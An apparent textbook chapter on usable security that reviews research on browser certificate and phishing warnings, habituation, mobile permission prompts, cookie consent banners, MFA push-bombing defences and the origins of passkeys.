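A password cannot show a bank customer whether he is sending it to the real bank, so the browser is supposed to do that. A site that uses HTTPS, the encrypted form of the web's HTTP protocol, presents a certificate for its public key, signed by a certificate authority. The browser checks that it recognizes the authority, that the certificate names the site the user asked for, and that the certificate has not expired. If any check fails, the browser shows a certificate warning, which researchers often call an SSL warning after an older name for the encryption.

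The warning means only that a site has failed to prove its identity. Suppose Dana, the payroll clerk, opens her bank's page in a café, and Mallory, who controls the café's network, answers in the bank's place with a certificate she made herself. No recognized authority signed it, so Dana gets a warning. But she would get much the same warning if the bank's administrator had forgotten to renew a certificate, if her laptop had the wrong date, or if the café's network had diverted her to its own sign-in page. The browser cannot distinguish these cases, so it leaves the decision to Dana, who usually knows even less about the cause.

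### How many false alarms for each attack

Suppose a browser has 100 million users, each of whom sees one false certificate warning a month. Each year, attackers intercept a connection from one user in 10,000, and the browser detects every attack. In a year it shows 10,000 warnings about real attacks and 1.2 billion about harmless faults, or 120,000 false warnings for each real one. A user could click through every warning for 40 years and still have a 99.6 percent chance of never having a connection intercepted.

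If turning back takes a minute each time, users together spend 2,000 hours to stop one attack. Unless an attack does a great deal of damage, Herley's complaint about security advice applies here too. The table shows what happens if websites and browsers remove most of the harmless causes of warnings.

| False warnings per user per year | Needless warnings for each real one | Time spent turning back for each attack stopped |
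|---|---|---|
| 12 | 120,000 | 2,000 hours |
| 1.2 | 12,000 | 200 hours |
| 0.12 | 1,200 | 20 hours |

Browsers also warn about phishing and malware, using lists of sites already identified as dangerous. These warnings can be far more reliable than certificate warnings. If Dana meets two a year and the list is right 95 percent of the time, she should nearly always obey them. But if both kinds of warning look the same, she may learn to respond to them in the same way, and of the 14 she sees in a year, only about 14 percent are real.

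### Signs that nobody missed

Early browsers mostly relied on signs that a connection was safe, such as a padlock, and expected users to notice when a sign was missing. Schechter, Dhamija and colleagues (2007), in *The Emperor’s New Security Indicators*, tested this with 67 customers of one bank, nearly all of them students. Each participant completed five online banking tasks alone on a laptop. The first two were normal. In the last three, a program on the laptop altered the bank's sign-in page to show progressively more obvious clues that something was wrong. The real connection to the bank stayed encrypted throughout.

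First, the padlock and the "https" in the address disappeared. Next, a notice replaced participants' site-authentication image, a picture that each customer had chosen and that the bank displayed before asking for a password. The bank had repeatedly told customers not to sign in without seeing the image. The notice, with "maintenance" misspelled, said that the bank was upgrading its "award winning" feature. Finally, participants saw a full-page warning, copied from Internet Explorer 7, that advised against continuing.

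One group played a doctor with a test account. A second group played the same doctor but read an extra paragraph saying that he wanted to keep his password safe. A third group used their own bank accounts. The table gives the number who entered a password despite each clue. The groups shrink because the researchers dropped people whose behaviour they could not confirm.

| Clue | Playing a role | Role with security instructions | Own account |
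|---|---|---|---|
| Padlock and "https" missing | 18 of 18 | 18 of 18 | 27 of 27 |
| Personal picture missing | 18 of 18 | 17 of 17 | 23 of 25 |
| Full-page warning | 10 of 18 | 12 of 17 | 8 of 22 |

Nobody stopped when the padlock disappeared, including the 27 people using their own accounts. That result is compatible with up to about one bank customer in ten reacting, but not with the padlock protecting most customers. Schechter and colleagues cautioned that the personal picture might have drawn attention away from the padlock. The picture may also have given customers false reassurance. Several institutions told them that seeing it meant it was safe to sign in, but an attacker sitting between the customer and the bank can fetch the picture and display it. One participant said he ignored the final warning because he then saw the correct picture.

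A missing sign is a poor warning because the user has to remember what should be there. The full-page warning did not require that, and it stopped 14 of the 22 people using their own accounts. However, everyone saw the clues in the same order, so the earlier ones may have made people suspicious before the full-page warning appeared.

### What role-playing does to an experiment

Of the 35 people who played either version of the doctor, 22 ignored the full-page warning, compared with 8 of the 22 who used their own accounts. Schechter and colleagues scored each person by how many clues they ignored, and found that people using their own accounts behaved significantly more securely than the two role-playing groups combined.

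The evidence for this difference is weaker than the percentages make it seem. The own-account group did not differ significantly from the people who played the doctor without extra instructions. The difference was significant only when the researchers added the group with security instructions, which behaved worst, perhaps by chance. They also excluded three people from the own-account group who said they had entered their passwords at the last step when the laptop's record showed they had not. Depending on what those three did, 32 to 44 percent of the own-account group ignored the warning.

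Even so, people plausibly take less care of a fictional doctor's money than of their own. The email studies by Whitten and Tygar and by Garfinkel also used role-playing, in their campaign scenario, and some of Garfinkel's participants might have been more suspicious if the secret had been their own. Role-playing less convincingly explains why some people encrypted a message with the wrong key, because they would not have known which key to use even if they had been more motivated.

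Using a real account does not make a laboratory study realistic. In *Commentary on new usable security research*, Patrick argued that Schechter and colleagues had misunderstood the psychology of taking part in research, and so overestimated how often people ignore these signs in real life. Schechter and colleagues acknowledged that participants may have felt safe in a university building, or obliged to finish the tasks to earn their 25 dollars. Three volunteers refused to take part because they worried about their banking data, which removed some of the most cautious people. Even if all three had joined and stopped when the picture disappeared, 82 percent of the own-account group would have signed in.

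The study also encouraged caution in some ways, because participants knew somebody was observing them and none had an urgent reason to log in, such as a bill due that evening. It is therefore good evidence that most people overlook missing security indicators, but a poor guide to the exact percentage who would go past a warning at home.

### Warnings that block the way

In *You've Been Warned*, Egelman, Cranor and Hong (2008) distinguished whether a browser warning gives information from whether it interrupts, two features that warnings often combine. They told 60 people in Pittsburgh that the study was about online shopping. Participants bought paper clips from Amazon and a cheap item from eBay with their own credit cards. After each purchase, the experimenter sent a phishing email that appeared to come from the shop, then told the participant to check their email. The links led to fake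 sign-in pages.

Of the 60 participants, 20 used Firefox 2, which dimmed a known phishing page and put a warning on top of it. Another 20 used Internet Explorer 7 and saw a full-page warning with an option to close the site. Both warnings were active, meaning that the user had to choose what to do before going on. Ten more participants saw a passive Internet Explorer warning, a small box with no options. The other ten, who used older browsers, saw no warning.

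| Warning | People | Followed a phishing link | Entered information on a fake page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox, active | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Internet Explorer, active | 20 | 19 | 9 |
| Internet Explorer, passive | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| None | 10 | 9 | 9 |

The passive warning appeared to be no more effective than no warning, though groups of ten are too small to rule out a difference. It could take five seconds to appear, and if the user had already started typing, the keystrokes dismissed it. Six of the ten people in that group missed it on at least one fake site for this reason.

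Active warnings protected people even when they did not understand the danger. Two Internet Explorer users closed the warning without reading it, returned to the email and clicked the link again. They did this four or five times, then gave up because they thought the site was broken. Nearly a third of the people who obeyed a warning believed their order would be cancelled, because they still thought the email was genuine. The researchers asked 25 people where the fake links had come from, and only three realized that the sender had no connection to either shop.

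The large difference between Firefox and Internet Explorer is harder to interpret. Participants used the browser they already had at home, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. But half of the people who saw the active Internet Explorer warning said they recognized it, compared with a fifth of the Firefox users. Egelman and colleagues thought many had confused it with Internet Explorer's certificate warning, which looked similar. One participant said, "Oh, I always ignore those", and another said he saw them daily. People distrusted the active warning, which had a high chance of being right, because they were used to a certificate warning that was usually wrong.

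Sunshine, Egelman and colleagues (2009), in *Crying Wolf*, then studied certificate warnings directly. They surveyed more than 400 internet users and used the answers to design two new warnings, which they compared with three existing ones in a laboratory study of 100 people. Participants saw the warnings while signing in to their bank and while using a library catalog. One of the new designs first asked users what kind of site they wanted to reach, such as a bank, because users know this and the browser may be unable to detect it.

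At the bank's site, about nine in ten people continued past the Firefox 2 and Internet Explorer 7 warnings. Just over half continued past the Firefox 3 warning, which required several steps to dismiss. The new designs stopped more people than the older warnings did, but roughly half of those who saw them still continued. The researchers concluded that designers could improve certificate warnings but would do better to eliminate most of them, by having browsers block clearly unsafe connections and stop warning about harmless ones.

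### Twenty-five million warnings

These laboratory results encouraged a belief that users ignore warnings whatever designers do. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) tested this belief against the behaviour of ordinary users. According to Threatpost, the study analyzed more than 25 million warnings shown by Firefox and Chrome in May and June 2013, using reports that the browsers sent automatically. It measured the click-through rate, the share of warnings that users dismiss to continue.

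| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware and phishing | About a tenth | About a quarter |
| Certificate | About a third | 70.2 percent |

Users heeded most malware and phishing warnings in both browsers, which contradicts the general claim that warnings do not work. The WeLiveSecurity news report *Warning fatigue means browser users ignore up to 70% of security alerts* (2013) used the highest rate of ignored warnings in its headline, although most users obeyed the warnings in the other three cases.

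Even the figure of 70.2 percent does not show that users made bad decisions. Akhawe and Felt wrote that either users were ignoring valid warnings or Chrome was annoying them with invalid ones. When nearly every warning is false, the click-through rate measures how people respond to false alarms. If users of the invented browser described earlier dismissed every false alarm and stopped at every real attack, they would be behaving perfectly, with a click-through rate of 99.999 percent. If they stopped at 30 percent of the false alarms and clicked through the warning for every real attack, the rate would look better, at 70 percent, even though their decisions were worse.

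This also explains part of the gap between the field and the laboratory. Every laboratory participant faced a simulated attack and was counted once. In the field, most certificate warnings came from harmless faults, and a person who visited the same faulty site every morning was counted many times. Laboratory participants also had a task to finish for an experimenter, while someone browsing at home can often leave a suspicious page without losing anything. In 2011 Andreas Sotirakopoulos and colleagues repeated and extended the Carnegie Mellon experiment on certificate warnings. They found that participants' behavior in the laboratory differed sharply from what they said they would do elsewhere, and attributed the difference to the safety of the laboratory. Browsers had changed as well, so results from Internet Explorer 7 were a poor guide to Chrome in 2013.

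Click-through rates differed between Firefox and Chrome partly because Firefox by default stored an exception permanently when a user accepted a faulty certificate, whereas Chrome at that time would later warn the user again. Suppose Ben opens the settings page of his home router on ten different days, accepting its self-signed certificate whenever he is warned, and turns back once at a warning for an unfamiliar online shop. Chrome would record ten click-throughs in 11 warnings, or 91 percent, while Firefox would record one in two, or 50 percent, even though Ben was equally careful in both browsers.

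The warning's appearance also affected how many people clicked through. Google tested a near copy of Firefox's warning in Chrome, which kept the users and the handling of exceptions the same. Fewer people clicked through, but the copy closed only part of the gap between the two browsers. The rest presumably came from differences in how the browsers remembered exceptions, who used them or which sites those people visited, and a better layout can't change any of these. CRN's *Google Chrome Users May Suffer From Attack Warning Fatigue* reports that Akhawe and Felt advised designers to limit the number of warnings users see.

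### What the redesign of Chrome's warning changed

Google's designers, including Felt, then rebuilt the certificate warning to help users understand the threat or, where that failed, to get them to turn back anyway. The first aim matches Saltzer and Schroeder's claim about mental models. The second allows for people who can be safe without an accurate model, like the shoppers who thought the fake site was broken.

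The new warning page used short, plain sentences under the heading "Your connection is not private". It had one prominent button, "Back to safety". The link to continue to the site was unobtrusive and appeared only after the user clicked "Advanced". The designers called this opinionated design because the layout recommends an answer instead of presenting two equal choices.

The designers tested the warning's wording with short surveys and the whole page in a field experiment. The share of users who turned back was nearly 30 percentage points higher than with the old warning, and the design became Chrome's standard. But the designers failed to produce a warning that people understood well. Simpler text did not reliably teach users what an attacker could see, or that an attacker may imitate a well-known site.

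The two results are consistent if most people followed the layout without reading much. This is useful when an attacker is present, but it also turned more people back from sites that were merely badly maintained, since the redesign did not make the browser any better at telling the two situations apart. When a warning is almost always false, getting more people to obey it harms users who needed the page and honest sites that lose visitors. A person who understood the warning could have made exceptions for the right sites.

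### How quickly attention fades

Habituation is the decline in a person's response to a signal that is repeated without consequence. In Egelman's study, people who recognized a warning were less likely to read all of it and more likely to ignore it. This is a correlation among at most 47 people, and those who had seen many warnings may have differed in other ways. Egelman and colleagues also describe an earlier study of Windows messages, in which users who had seen a warning several times began to dismiss it unread and continued to do so when a similar warning appeared in a different situation.

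In a study reported in 2015, Bonnie Anderson, Anthony Vance and colleagues observed the process more directly by scanning people's brains as they looked at security warnings repeatedly. They used functional magnetic resonance imaging, which tracks changes in blood flow as a sign of brain activity. Activity in the areas that process vision dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning and declined further with each repetition. If the same thing happens outside the scanner, users pay much less attention to a warning the second time they see it.

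The group then followed people over a five-day working week, using brain scans and eye tracking, and published the results in 2018. Attention to the warnings declined over the week and recovered only partly overnight, when participants saw no warnings. Someone who sees the same warning every working day therefore starts most mornings paying it less attention than at first.

Anderson, Vance and colleagues also tested polymorphic warnings, which changed their appearance, for example in color or layout, each time they appeared. In both experiments, attention to these warnings declined substantially less than attention to unchanging ones. In a separate three-week field experiment with warnings about phone apps' permissions, people obeyed the standard warnings less and less. Obedience to the changing warnings fell more slowly and was still high at the end.

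The brain responds less to familiar pictures in general, so a weaker response in the visual areas does not prove that a person has made a worse decision. The field experiment matters more because it measured what people did. But it lasted only three weeks, whereas people use browsers for years, and they may eventually get used to varied warnings too. Changing a warning's appearance also makes it harder to know what a genuine one looks like, which could help a criminal who draws a fake one on his own page.

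A person may ignore a warning because he has stopped seeing it, or because he has read it 20 times and found it wrong each time. A new color can help with the first problem but does little about the second, which is warning fatigue in the strict sense, because the user who looks again finds another false alarm. In the invented example, changing the color would not reduce the number of needless warnings below 120,000.

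### Making people look at the key fact

Designers can draw attention to the one detail that should decide the user's answer, rather than make the whole warning more noticeable. Suppose a program asks for permission to install and lists its publisher as "Micr0soft", with a zero. A user who reads that name carefully has a good reason to refuse, but one who has approved 50 similar requests will probably look only for the button.

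In 2013, Cristian Bravo-Lillo and colleagues tested ways of drawing users' attention to important text, which they called attractors. Some only highlighted the text. Others briefly delayed users, for instance by making them wait, move the pointer across the text or type it out before they could continue. In two experiments, participants needed to install what appeared to be a browser add-on to complete a task on another site. Those who saw the delaying attractors were significantly less likely to ignore clues that the software might be harmful.

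In the third experiment, participants answered the same dialog repeatedly while the attractors pointed to a field that did not matter. Then the field changed to contain critical information. People who had used attractors that kept them from proceeding right away were two to three times as likely to make an informed decision as people who had seen a plain dialog.

Because everyone in that experiment had seen many repetitions, it could not show how much repetition had reduced attention. A 2014 follow-up by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues added groups that saw fewer repetitions. Without an attractor, the share of people who responded to the change was about a third as large after more repetitions as after fewer. Some attractors also lost effectiveness with repetition, but the two that made people interact with the changing text did not.

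This is the best evidence in the section that a design can resist habituation, though it comes from a single sitting and an artificial task. The design works by requiring the user's attention for every warning, including the false ones. If the invented browser made people spend ten seconds on each certificate warning, its users would spend about 333 hours for each real attack, even if they continued every time. That effort draws on the same compliance budget as passwords and screen locks. Forced attention makes sense for a rare decision when the text distinguishes a safe case from a dangerous one. A certificate warning often contains no such text, because an expired certificate and an attacker's certificate both come with an error code that Dana cannot interpret.

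### Removing the causes

Many false certificate warnings appeared because site owners had avoided the cost or trouble of getting a proper certificate. In late 2015, Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit certificate authority, began offering the public free certificates, with software that could renew them automatically. Owners no longer had to make their own certificates to save money, or remember when to replace them. *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) reports that the share of page visits in Chrome that used HTTPS rose from about 30 to 45 percent in 2015 to between 95 and 99 percent around 2020, and has changed little since.

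This growth made the old signs of safety less informative. A padlock shows that a connection is encrypted, but many people took it to mean that the site was honest, and criminals could get free certificates too. Browsers had displayed a company's name in green if it had bought an extended validation certificate, which requires an authority to check that the company legally exists. Egelman and colleagues cite a study in which these certificates did not protect people from phishing. People in the study who had read a help file about the certificates became less suspicious of fake sites that triggered no warning. *Browser Interfaces and Extended Validation* (2009) asked whether the certificates would improve trust in the internet or be "a further compromise to usable security for ordinary users".

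Chrome stopped showing company names beside the address in 2019, and in 2023 it replaced the padlock with a neutral settings icon. In Schechter's earlier study, no participant withheld a password when the padlock disappeared, which showed that removing it would take away little protection. Once nearly all sites use encryption, a browser can mark only the unencrypted ones.

Chrome first marked unencrypted sites with a "Not Secure" label. *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* (DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues, 2026) explains that users may overlook this passive label, which appears only after the connection has exposed their data. Some unencrypted pages redirect to an encrypted one before the browser can show the label, but an attacker can still use the brief unencrypted connection to send the visitor elsewhere. A warning that appears before the connection avoids these problems,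 but in 2015 it would have interrupted more than half of all page visits.

Thompson and colleagues announced in October 2025 that Chrome would show this warning by default a year later. Chrome 154 began reaching desktop users on September 22, 2026, with the warning turned on, as 窓の杜's *「Google Chrome 154」が公開、HTTP接続時に警告する「Ask before HTTP」が既定有効に* (2026) reported. On October 21, DeBlasio and colleagues wrote that Google had extended the default to all users.

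Google reduced the number of warnings before turning them on. Chrome warns users only on their first visit to an unencrypted site, and again only if they have stayed away for at least two weeks. It also exempts private addresses, such as the settings page of a home router. Millions of homes use the same router address, such as 192.168.0.1, so no certificate authority can verify who owns it. An attacker would also have to be on the same local network to tamper with the page. When private addresses were left out of the count, the encrypted share of visits rose from 84 to nearly 97 percent on Linux and from 95 to 98 percent on Windows.

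In a trial with a small percentage of users, the median user saw less than one warning a week. Google also asked companies responsible for many of the remaining unencrypted visits to switch to HTTPS. After the launch, nearly 95 percent of desktop users saw no warnings in a given week and fewer than 1 percent saw three or more, according to Help Net Security's *Chrome puts insecure sites behind a permission prompt* (2026).

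The base rate of attacks is still low. If slightly more than 5 percent of the invented browser's 100 million users see one warning each week, they will see at least 260 million warnings a year. With the same 10,000 attacks, even if all of them came through unencrypted pages, there would be 26,000 needless warnings for each real one. Most people who click "Continue to site" will reach an old but harmless page. The improvement is that most users will see the warning too rarely to learn to dismiss it by reflex, and the partial recovery that Vance and colleagues measured overnight can continue for weeks or months between warnings.

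People who see three or more warnings a week probably use old sites for work or a hobby. They will get the most practice in clicking through, and they also make the most unencrypted connections that an attacker could exploit. Google's figures on interruptions also don't show how many people turn back when it matters. For the remaining unencrypted sites, having the owner install a certificate is more reliable than a warning because it needs no decision from the visitor.

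## Permission screens, consent banners and sign-in approvals

Browser warnings appear because something may be wrong, but permission prompts usually appear when nothing is. If Ben installs a weather app and it asks for his location, he should probably agree. Permission prompts protect him only if he notices an unusual request, such as a card game asking to read his text messages.

### Android's installation screens

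Early versions of Android, Google's phone system, asked users to approve an app's permissions before installing it. After pressing "Download", the user saw a list of what the app would be able to do, drawn from 134 defined permissions, and could accept the whole list or cancel. Google put the request at installation because it feared that frequent prompts would lead people to agree to all of them.

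*Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) reported a survey of 308 Android users and a laboratory study of 25. In the survey, 17.5 percent said they had looked at the permissions when they last installed an app. In the laboratory study, participants installed a coupon app and then described the permissions page they had just passed. Of 24 people, four had looked at the permissions. Ten knew about them but had not looked, including three who said they had stopped looking. The other ten did not know they existed. About 90 percent of apps requested at least one permission, so the list rarely distinguished suspicious apps from others.

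The survey also tested what people understood, and only eight of 302 respondents (2.6 percent) answered all three of their questions correctly. That figure understates their understanding, because an answer counted as correct only if it included every correct option and no wrong one. More than half of the answers included at least one correct option. Even the researchers discovered only later that any app could view and delete photos without permission, which changed the right answer to one question.

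Many mistakes came from the large category headings. The permission to place phone calls appeared under "Services that cost you money". 27 people thought it let the app charge their credit card, and 30 knew it let the app place calls.

Better headings would not have helped users notice that a permission was missing. Felt and colleagues asked each laboratory participant whether an app on their own phone could send text messages without their knowledge, and only nine of 25 answered correctly. To answer no, a person had to know that Android had a separate permission for sending texts and see that it was not on the list. Even a participant with some experience of writing Android apps answered incorrectly.

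In the survey, 57 percent of respondents claimed that permissions had once stopped them from installing an app, but only five of the 25 laboratory participants could give details of such a case. Two of those five understood very few permissions. Felt and colleagues suggested that the informed minority, about a fifth of the laboratory group, could protect other users by writing reviews.

### Asking at the moment of use

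iPhones showed a permission request the first time an app tried to use a particular kind of data, and Android adopted this method in version 6.0. If Ben taps "Find stores near me" and a request for his location appears, he can see the reason for it. The phone applies his answer whenever the same app tries to use that data again.

For *Android Permissions Remystified* (2015), Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues gave 36 people modified Android phones for a week to find out how often apps used sensitive data. Apps obtained such data, mostly the phone's location, 5,111 times per person per day, or about once every 17 seconds, which is too often for anyone to answer a prompt each time. Three quarters of all requests for protected resources came when the user had no sign that the app was running, often with the screen off. Android had an icon for GPS use, but it appeared for only 0.04 percent of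 location requests because apps mostly located the phone in other ways, such as from nearby cell towers.

At the end of the week, participants saw screenshots of what they had been doing when an app made a request. Thirty of the 36 would have blocked at least one request, and together they would have blocked 35 percent of the 423 they reviewed. They objected to 43 percent of requests from apps they could not see, compared with 29 percent from visible ones. Their most common reason was that they thought the app did not need the data; one participant, for example, did not know why an alarm clock needed their location.

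A first answer can therefore be a poor guide to later ones. In *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions*, Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2017) asked 131 people, about once a day, whether they would have allowed something an app had just done. Participants would have denied 60 percent of the 4,224 requests. For the typical participant, the first answer about an app and a kind of data correctly predicted later answers about the same pair roughly 84 percent of the time.

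But asking once worked best for people whose answers rarely varied. The first answer was right 93 percent of the time for the 53 percent of participants who allowed or refused nearly everything, but only 64 percent of the time for the rest, whose answers depended on the circumstances.

Wijesekera and colleagues also built a program that learned from a person's earlier answers and asked only when it was unsure. They report that it predicted decisions correctly 96.8 percent of the time. People with fixed habits again raise the average. One version was 92 percent accurate overall but only 75 percent accurate for people whose decisions depended on the circumstances.

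### What people refuse when it counts

In both of these studies, participants lost nothing by refusing, because their answers did not affect the phone. *A Large Scale Study of User Behavior, Expectations and Engagement* (Cao, Xia and colleagues, 2021) recorded real decisions by 1,719 people in ten countries and regions over 30 days, and they refused only 16.7 percent of requests. A real refusal might disable a feature they wanted, and apps often ask just when the user is trying to use one. The earlier studies also asked about background activity that would never have produced a prompt. The lower refusal rate therefore doesn't show that people were happy with everything their apps did afterwards.

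Cao and colleagues found that people refused 26.9 percent of the permission requests they had not expected and 12.2 percent of those they had. The difference remained after controlling for the type of permission and for differences among people and among apps. It is reasonable to be suspicious of an unexpected request, but that won't protect people from an app they already expect to be intrusive.

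People refused 7.1 percent of requests that came with an explanation from the app and 15.4 percent of those without one, but the explanations may have helped people refuse earlier instead of persuading them to agree. Some apps showed the explanation in a separate window with a "Not now" button, and a user who pressed it might never see Android's official prompt. Cao and colleagues found 540 such refusals and left them out of these rates. They had collected 1,804 explanations that led to a decision in the official prompt. If the 7.1 percent refers to those, adding the 540 would raise the refusal rate to about 28 percent, well above the rate for unexplained requests.

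An app's explanation for requesting a permission can also be false. Cao and colleagues cite an analysis of about 83,000 Android apps in which a significant proportion of the stated purposes were incorrect. The phone's own prompts don't correct these errors. According to *Can Systems Explain Permissions Better?*, they offer very little information about what a permission covers or what its risks are.

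Giving people more specific options can help more than giving them explanations. Android 10 let people limit an app's location access to when they were using the app, and two thirds of those who granted location access on that version chose this option. It restricts access to roughly the situation in which the person decided to allow it.

### Cookie banners

Websites use cookies, small files stored by the browser, to keep people signed in and to track them for advertising. European law requires consent for cookies that a service does not strictly need. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) of 2018, that consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. In mid-2018, about 62 percent of popular websites in Europe showed a consent notice.

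Utz, Degeling and colleagues examined 1,000 consent notices in *(Un)informed Consent* (2019). About 86 percent gave visitors no real choice, offering at most a button to confirm, and 57 percent steered them toward agreeing, for example by highlighting one button or ticking boxes in advance. The researchers then ran three experiments on a German shopping site, showing different notices to different visitors.

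| What they varied | Visitors | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Position on the screen | 14,135 | Visitors responded most to notices at the lower left and least to bars at the top |
| Number of choices, highlighting and ticked boxes | 36,530 | More visitors accepted tracking when they had only a yes-or-no choice, or when the design favored acceptance; with no boxes ticked in advance, fewer than 0.1 percent allowed every purpose |
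| Wording and a link to the privacy policy | 32,225 | "Cookies" seemed to draw more responses than "your data" but less acceptance; the link did not increase responses |

Ticking a box in advance gives visitors no new information about tracking, so it can hardly have changed their opinion of it. If it changes how many visitors accept, some of the recorded consent comes from the design of the notice. But the figure of 0.1 percent does not prove that nearly everyone objects to tracking, because leaving the boxes empty took the least effort.

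In a follow-up survey of just over 100 visitors, a common reason for accepting was the belief that the site would not work otherwise. The survey was small and voluntary, and all three experiments used one shop, so the percentages may differ on other sites. The objection to calling such consent informed does not depend on the exact percentages, because some notices asked people to judge up to 400 advertising companies while they were trying to look at a product.

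### The EU's attempt to reduce the banners

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changes to cookie consent rules as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify digital law. Maruccia's *Europe wants to kill the cookie pop-ups they created* reports that users would be able to accept or refuse with one click, and sites would have to respect the answer for at least six months. Later, browsers would send people's choices to websites automatically. The German report *Deutschland und Google wollen Cookie-Banner retten* notes that news media would have been exempt to protect their advertising income. The Commission's signal would have been binding, unlike Do Not Track, a similar signal that browsers had offered more than 15 years earlier and advertisers ignored.

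Germany and France were among the member states that opposed the browser signal. Kollnig (2026), in *Digital Omnibus Proposal Could Finally End Europe's Cookie Banner Problem*, attributes the opposition to fears for media revenue and says Google encouraged those fears. He notes that California has had such a signal since 2020 and that online advertising did not collapse. Kollnig helps develop this technology and acknowledges that California's signal covers only the sale and sharing of data, so the comparison is encouraging but not conclusive.

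On October 21, 2026, the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, agreed on a negotiating position that omits the browser signal, according to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026). The Council would let sites use more cookies without asking, for purposes such as measuring audiences and keeping devices secure. It would also require sites to let users refuse with a single click and bar sites from asking again for the same purpose for at least four months, as Playtech.ro's *UE vrea să elimine o parte dintre mesajele enervante* reports.

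None of this is law yet. Talks with the Council can't begin until Parliament settles its own position, which *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* expects in February 2027. Under the Council's text, someone who regularly visits 100 sites that track visitors and always refuses consent could still face 300 banners a year. The extra exemptions would remove some banners, but they would do so by allowing more data collection without consent.

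### Approving a sign-in

Many employers require a password and a second proof of identity. With push approval, a sign-in attempt sends a notification to the employee's phone, and the employee taps "Approve" to allow the sign-in. A thief who has only the password cannot get in unless the employee approves the attempt.

Attackers responded by sending sign-in requests until somebody approved one. In *Implementing Number Matching in MFA Applications* (2022), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) calls this "MFA fatigue" or "push bombing". MFA stands for multifactor authentication, the use of more than one kind of proof of identity. According to SecurityWeek, people may accept because the many prompts annoy or confuse them.

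The best-known case is the breach of the ride-hailing company Uber in September 2022. According to Uber's *Security update* (2022), an attacker had probably bought a contractor's password after malware on the contractor's own device exposed it. The attacker repeatedly tried to sign in, and each attempt sent the contractor an approval request. The requests initially kept the attacker out, but the contractor eventually accepted one.

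An attacker gets another chance with every sign-in request he sends, and he needs only one approval. If an employee has a 2 percent chance of approving any one false request, whether by accident or to make the phone stop, the chance that he approves at least one of 50 is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64 percent. The real figure may be higher if the employee gets tired or lower if he gets suspicious. Habituation adds to the danger, because someone who signs in five times a day approves more than 1,000 genuine requests in a working year.

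Unlike Dana with her certificate warning, this employee knows what he needs to know, which is whether he is trying to sign in. Number matching makes him use that knowledge by showing a number on the sign-in screen that he has to type into the phone app to approve. If a thief started the attempt, the number is on the thief's screen, where the employee can't see it. If he typed a random two-digit number to stop the interruptions, he would be right only one time in 100, whereas a careless tap on "Approve" always worked.

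CISA (2022) recommends number matching only as an interim measure for organizations that cannot yet adopt phishing-resistant sign-in. Number matching stops employees from blindly approving requests, but an employee lured to a fake sign-in page believes he started the attempt himself and will type in the real number if the page shows it to him.

### Which requests people can judge

Three conditions seem to matter most: how often the request comes, whether users can connect it with something they are doing, and whether they have the information their answer should be based on.

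| Request | Frequency | Connection with the task | Deciding information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Android's installation list | Once per app | Weak, since he has not used the app | Mostly missing |
| Prompt at first use | About 12 in the 2017 study period | Strong at first, often absent later | Partly available |
| Cookie banner | On most popular European sites | Weak | Mostly missing |
| Push approval | At each sign-in, or many times during an attack | Strong only if he is signing in | In his head, but easy to ignore |
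| Number matching | At each sign-in | Strong, since he needs the sign-in screen | On the screen, if the page is genuine |

Android's installation list shows that asking rarely is not enough, and neither is good information if the user can answer by reflex. The evidence for this comparison is indirect because the permission studies measured what people noticed, understood or wanted without establishing which requests were harmful, so a refusal could have been a mistake.

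A designer can sometimes avoid asking for permission by treating the user's action as permission, as with the word processor that may read only the files its user opens. Felt and colleagues discuss similar proposals for phones, such as giving an app access to the camera when the user presses a camera button. Wijesekera and colleagues object that this cannot cover every case, because apps use protected data far too often for the user to trigger each use, and they have legitimate reasons to use it when the user hasn't pressed anything. A navigation app, for example, has to keep checking the driver's location after he puts the phone down.

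## Passkeys and how well they work in practice

Number matching stops careless approvals, but the employee still has to notice when a sign-in page is fake. Passkeys remove that task. For decades before passkeys, researchers proposed replacements for the password that almost nobody adopted.

In *The Quest to Replace Passwords* (2012), Bonneau, Herley and colleagues rated 35 password replacements on 25 benefits. Eight concern usability, such as having nothing to remember and recovering easily after a loss. Six concern deployment, such as low cost and compatibility with existing websites, and eleven concern security, such as resistance to phishing and guessing. Each scheme got full, partial or no credit for each benefit. The researchers assumed that websites would store passwords properly but that people would reuse them and choose weak ones, because the advice against doing so was often unreasonable.

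No scheme came close to offering all 25 benefits, and none kept every benefit of passwords. A password costs almost nothing, works in any browser and requires nothing to carry, and someone who forgets it can usually reset it by email. A hardware device can resist phishing far better, but customers have to carry it, and a website that sent two $25 devices to each of its million customers would spend $50 million.

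These ratings are expert judgments, and Bonneau and colleagues disclosed that they had helped invent four of the schemes. They also declined to name a winner, because the weight of each benefit depends on the purpose. A bank that gave phishing resistance three times the weight of compatibility with existing websites would prefer a device with only the first benefit to a password with only the second. A hobby forum with the opposite weights would keep passwords. The finding that every replacement lacked some benefit of passwords does not depend on the weights.

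Large services had also found ways to cope with the weaknesses of passwords. Bonneau, Herley and colleagues (2015) wrote that they did so by adding smarter checks behind the scenes. For example, a service can ask for more proof of identity when a correct password comes from an unfamiliar device.

### From security keys to passkeys

A hardware security key is a small device that holds private keys and signs a website's request when the user touches it. The FIDO (Fast IDentity Online) Alliance, an industry group formed in July 2012, developed standards for these devices. At first, people mostly used them as a second proof of identity after a password.

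In March 2019 the World Wide Web Consortium adopted Web Authentication, or WebAuthn, as a web standard. It gave websites a common way to ask a browser for a signature, whether the private key was on a separate device or inside the user's phone or laptop. Keeping the key on a phone meant one less thing to carry. Stajano (2026), in *Users are not ungrateful*, recalls that many banks switched from login devices to phone apps in the 2010s to avoid losing customers to competitors that already had.

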